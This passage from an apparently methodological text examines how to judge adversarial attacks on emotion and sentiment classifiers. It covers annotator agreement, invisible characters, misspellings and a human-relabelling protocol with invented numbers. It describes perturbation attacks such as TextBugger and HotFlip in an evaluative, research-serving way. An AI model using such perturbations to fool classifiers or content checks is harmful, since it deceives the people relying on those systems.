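Demszky and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If $p_o$ is the share of texts on which two people agree and $p_e$ the share expected by chance, then

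$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Suppose two people each mark anger in 10 of 100 comments but have four of those comments in common. When one marks anger, the other does so only 40% of the time. They still agree on 88 of the 100 comments, mainly because both leave most comments unmarked. Chance alone would produce 82% agreement, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.33.

The measured kappa for anger was 0.31, close to the value in this example. Kappa was lowest for grief (0.10) and highest for gratitude (0.75), perhaps because people often express gratitude with a plain "thank you". For the six emotions in the 2025 competition, it ranged from 0.24 for disgust to 0.39 for fear.

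Some of this disagreement arises because the emotion categories are close in meaning. Demszky and colleagues found that ratings for annoyance and anger tended to be correlated, as did those for nervousness and fear. Their BERT classifier also confused similar emotions. Its average F-score was 0.46 with all the categories, 0.64 when they were grouped into six broader emotions, and 0.69 when they were grouped by sentiment. A change from "annoyance" to "anger" after an edit is therefore weaker evidence of an error than a change from "gratitude" to "anger".

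Annotators also differ in how many labels they use for an emotion. *EmoS* (2026), which describes a newer emotion benchmark, distinguishes annotators who split a complex emotion into several labels from those who name only the dominant one, and treats neither habit as more correct. For example, one person might mark remorse as sadness, disappointment and remorse, while another marks only remorse.

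The final label can depend on which annotators read the text. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) reports an average of 3.6 annotations per comment in GoEmotions, and the 82 annotators differed greatly in how many comments they labelled. With so few annotations per comment, replacing one annotator could change the majority label.

### When readers are divided

In an invented example, six of ten readers call the message "I can't believe you did that" angry and four call it sad. An attacker adds three dots at the end. Of ten new readers who see the altered message, four call it angry and six call it sad. The classifier changes its label from anger to sadness.

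The attack counts as a success by the usual measure because the label changed. But the classifier agreed with six readers before the edit and six after it. If it had kept "anger", the researchers would have called it robust, even though only four readers would have agreed with it.

The split doesn't prove that the dots changed the feeling either. If readers in general were evenly divided between anger and sadness for both versions, at least six of the first ten would choose anger 38% of the time, and at least six of the second ten would choose sadness equally often. Both results would occur together in about 14% of such experiments, even if the edit had no effect.

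The flip shows that the classifier is sensitive to the dots, which may be worth knowing if it labels the text "anger" with 99% confidence. The flip is much stronger evidence of an error when ten out of ten readers see anger in both versions.

### Invisible characters and misspellings

A classifier shouldn't change its label because of a zero-width character, even when readers disagree about the feeling a message expresses. If the displayed text is identical, readers have no reason to judge it differently. If readers split 6–4 on a message, the new label might still be defensible, but the classifier has assigned two labels to what readers see as one text. Researchers only need to check that the characters are invisible in the fonts and programs their readers use. Look-alike letters need a closer check, since some differ slightly from the originals.

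Many misspellings also leave the sentiment intact. The table compares tests in which people labelled both altered and unaltered texts. The last column gives $r$, calculated as above, which is the share of texts whose sentiment would have to be reversed to explain the drop.

| Test | Edits | Original label, unaltered texts | Original label, altered texts | Implied reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
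| TextBugger | Mostly misspellings | 95.5% | 94.9% | 1% |
| Pruthi and colleagues | One or two misspellings | 98% | 96% | 2% |
| Liu and colleagues, Yelp | Misspellings in many words | 91.2% | 82.2% | 11% |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Replaced words | 88.8% | 71.9% | 22% |

The tests used different texts and readers, and TextBugger's also included toxic comments, so small differences between the rows mean little. The 2% in the second row is a single review out of 50. Still, the assumption that readers keep the original label is much better supported for a few misspellings than for replaced words.

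A misspelling can produce a different word. Abad Rocamora and colleagues excluded such edits when they trained CLIP but not when they tested how well it classified text, so some of the edits that caused errors may have changed the text's meaning.

All the tests in the table concern sentiment or toxicity. Readers in these tests didn't choose between emotions such as anger and sadness, so the results can't show how often a misspelling changes the emotion a text expresses. HotFlip's test with readers doesn't help either, because it was about news topics.

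### Testing an attack with fresh labels

A sound test would use new human labels for the altered texts instead of copying the labels from the originals. The readers who label them shouldn't see the originals first, because they would then know what the altered versions are supposed to mean. Other readers should label the unaltered texts under the same conditions, to show how much people disagree without an attack. Both groups should do the classifier's task, such as identifying the emotion the writer expresses, rather than judge whether two texts are similar.

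The researchers should then report how far the readers agreed and score the contested texts separately. Take again the attack that changes 720 of a classifier's 900 correct labels, a success rate of 80%. The researchers draw 200 of the 720 texts at random and show each version to ten readers. They call a version clear if at least eight choose the same label. These are invented results:

| Readers' judgement | Texts | Share of the 900 |
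|---|---|---|
| Both versions clear, with the original label | 120 | 48% |
| Both versions clear, but with different labels | 30 | 12% |
| At least one version contested | 50 | 20% |

The confirmed success rate is 48%, not 80%. Counting every contested text as a classifier error would raise it to 68%. In the remaining 12% of texts, the edit changed the feeling readers saw, so the classifier may have been right to change its label.

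The threshold of eight is a compromise. If readers are evenly divided between two labels, at least eight of ten will agree by chance about 11% of the time. The chance that the original and altered versions both reach eight with the same label is below 1%, so few such texts would be counted as confirmed errors. Where a text can express several emotions at once, the researchers would count agreement separately for each emotion.

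This example needs 4,000 labels, which would cost $240 at the six cents per label that Morris and colleagues paid for comparisons of meaning.
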